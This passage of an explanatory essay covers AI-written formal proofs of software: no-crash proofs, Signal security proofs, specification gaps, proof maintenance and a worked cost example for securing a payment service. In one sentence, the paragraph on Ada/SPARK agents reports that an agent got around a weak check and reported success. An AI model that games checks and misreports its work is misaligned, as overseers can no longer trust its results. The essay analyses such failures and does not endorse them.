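Anthropic's project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. Claude had to prove that the program exits normally for every possible input under 64 MB. According to OpenNET, the proofs have about 180 million lines, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Trying to prove a program correct can therefore also reveal flaws, even when the proof fails.

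Anthropic also published specifications that Claude couldn't prove, so the 239 successes don't give a success rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V. Most servers use x86, so their owners can't rely on these proofs for the versions they run. The proofs also establish only a narrow property, because a library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer.

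The Signal proofs are about a richer set of properties, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read older messages. The proofs are for AArch64, the processor design in most phones, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that they cover a small command-line program linked to Signal's code and exclude key generation. If Signal generated predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages without contradicting any of the theorems. To test the method, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and each broke a security theorem. This is more direct evidence that a proof can stop real flaws than a library's low bug count is, though two bugs are a small sample.

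People don't need to read millions of lines of AI-written proof, and almost nobody will. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that an AI model can safely invent nonsense in a proof because the checker will reject it. People do have to trust the specifications and the model of the processor, which for Signal total about 26,000 lines, compared with 6.5 million lines of proof. A mistake in those 26,000 lines could have the same effect as the wrong constant in libcrux.

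The best agent in *Vero* proved none of the specifications for the hardest programs. Agents did worst on rules that involve several parts of a program. They tended to try to prove each rule separately instead of first proving general facts they could reuse. Sometimes an agent rewrote one part to make it easier to prove and broke proofs elsewhere. The same could happen in a payment system where dozens of services share one rule about balances.

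### What a proved theorem leaves open

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that computer-checked proofs are getting easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math finished a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The original proof was about 15,000 pages long.

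In both cases, mathematicians had already agreed on what to prove. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A payment company that wants to prove "no customer can spend more than $1,000 a day" first has to decide when a day starts for a travelling customer and whether a refund restores part of the limit. Different answers require different programs, and an AI might be able to prove any of them correct.

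Even a precise and useful property can fail to cover what attackers do. De Moura describes an AI that converted zlib to Lean and proved that, for files under 1 GB, decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. But an attacker would normally write a malformed file by hand instead of using the verified compressor, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens when someone opens that file. That case would need a separate proof, such as a proof of Anthropic's no-crash property.

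AI can make the same kind of omission when it writes both the program and the proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote verified security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for proof. The work cost 20 to 40 times less than before. But one encoder was correct for only one of its intended settings, and a key derivation function passed every proof with two parts in the wrong order. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

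In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the difficulty has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with those choices, but the failures above support their argument. They also describe a developer at Anthropic who had Claude write a formal model of one of the company's own programs and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. The fixes were useful even though the model didn't establish that the rest of the program was correct.

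AI may also help people find missing rules. Logic bugs break a program's implicit rules without crashing it, so automated tools rarely detect them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to look for them, and the simplest worked best. As with contracts, each bug found can become a new rule to prove.

### The race after each code change

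In the experiments described earlier, one exploit for Chrome's V8 engine cost about $1,400. A first proof of a large component still costs more, but the attacker's advantage is smaller than those costs suggest. An attacker has to pay for a new exploit when a vendor fixes the old flaw, while a proof rules out every flaw that would break the proven property for as long as the code and the assumptions stay the same.

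Critical software usually keeps changing, and its proofs may need repair when it does. Suppose a component changes 200 times a year. If every change needed a person-week of proof repair, as a small addition to seL4 once did, the owner would need about four full-time experts. AI has repaired the proof of a small contract in under two hours after minor edits. At two hours each, 200 repairs would take 400 hours of computer time, and people would mainly have to review changes to the specification. Nobody has shown that AI can keep making such repairs this quickly for years in a large program. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* calls maintenance the next challenge, and *PROMISE* (2026) tests AI on 223 seL4 theorems partly because generated proofs must keep working as the surrounding code changes.

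How much of a system is verified matters at least as much as how quickly it is verified. If a system has ten independent entry points, each with a 5% chance a year that attackers find and use a flaw, the chance of at least one break-in that year is about 40%. Proving nine of them secure lowers it to 5%. If better AI raises the chance for each unproved entry point to 50%, the same nine proofs still leave a 50% chance of a break-in. The owner would gain more from closing or isolating the last entry point than from improving the proofs of the other nine.

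Unverified code can also break the guarantees proved for verified code in the same program. If verified and unverified C code share memory, a flaw in the unverified code can let it overwrite data that the proof assumes no other code can change. Customers can't tell from a vendor's claim of "90% verified" whether the other 10% can corrupt the verified part in this way.

### Dividing up a payment service

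The following example, with invented sizes and losses, shows how a payment service could choose between proof and cheaper defences. The first cost column uses seL4's 20 person-years at $200,000 each, or about $460 per line of code. The second assumes that AI makes proof 20 to 40 times cheaper, the saving reported for Ada/SPARK.

| Component | Lines of code | Expected loss from flaws per year | Proof at seL4's cost | Proof with AI |
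|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger that moves money between accounts | 5,000 | $1 million | $2.3 million | $58,000–115,000 |
| Reader for payment files, written in C | 30,000 | $500,000 | $13.8 million | $345,000–690,000 |
| Website and fraud checks | 300,000 | $400,000 | $138 million | $3.5–6.9 million |
| Operating system and database | 30 million | $600,000 | $13.8 billion | $345–690 million |

**Prove the ledger.** With AI, the proof would pay for itself in three to six weeks if it prevented all the expected losses, and in a few months even if it prevented only a quarter of them. The company should also process payments through a single queue, which removes most of the concurrency problem. If each payment takes a millisecond, the queue can handle 1,000 a second. The specification would include at least these rules:

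- the total of all balances changes only through recorded deposits and withdrawals
- no account goes below its agreed limit
- each payment takes effect at most once, even if the instruction arrives twice
- the ledger eventually pays or refuses every instruction it accepts

**Rewriting the file reader** in a memory-safe language would prevent errors such as writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. The new reader could still take the German amount "1,000", which means one, for a thousand. If the rewrite costs $200,000 and removes 70% of the expected loss, it pays for itself in about seven months, compared with eight to 17 months for a proof that removes all of the loss. The actual percentage depends on the program. Memory errors accounted for only 14 of the 81 flaws that curl confirmed in 2026, but for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. Android's share fell to 24% by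 2024, after Google began writing more new code in memory-safe languages while leaving much of the old code alone.

The company could also do both. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes writing new cryptographic code for Windows and Azure in the safe part of Rust, then proving it correct in Lean. For the existing C reader, a no-crash proof like Anthropic's might become cheaper than a rewrite once such proofs work for ordinary servers.

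The company should isolate the website and fraud checks instead of proving them correct, because even with AI, a proof would take at least eight years to pay for itself, and the code probably changes every week. It should put the website on separate machines that can only send payment instructions to the ledger in a fixed format. An attacker who controls the website could still send a correctly formatted payment from any customer's account, and the ledger would make it without breaking a rule. If each customer's phone signs the payment and the ledger checks the signature, the website can no longer forge payments. The ledger's proof then has to cover the signature check. A limit on payments to new recipients would reduce losses from stolen phones.

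**The operating system and database would still need patching.** No single customer can afford to prove them correct, though a vendor could spread the cost over millions of customers. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that, with AI, security may no longer depend on racing to fix the next flaw. But Galois sells formal verification, and in this example nearly 99% of the code would still depend on patches. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* more modestly suggests verifying small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a plan for getting people to adopt them, and using other defences for larger ones.

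The company should start with the machine that runs the ledger, because an attacker who controls its operating system can change the balances directly, even if the ledger's code has been proved correct. Running the ledger on seL4 would reduce that risk but might require new drivers and a different database. If the company keeps an ordinary operating system, it can remove every program the ledger doesn't need and allow only one kind of connection. When an urgent fix affects the ledger, the company should tighten payment limits, release the fix after testing and repair the proof afterwards, since attackers may already be working from the published patch.
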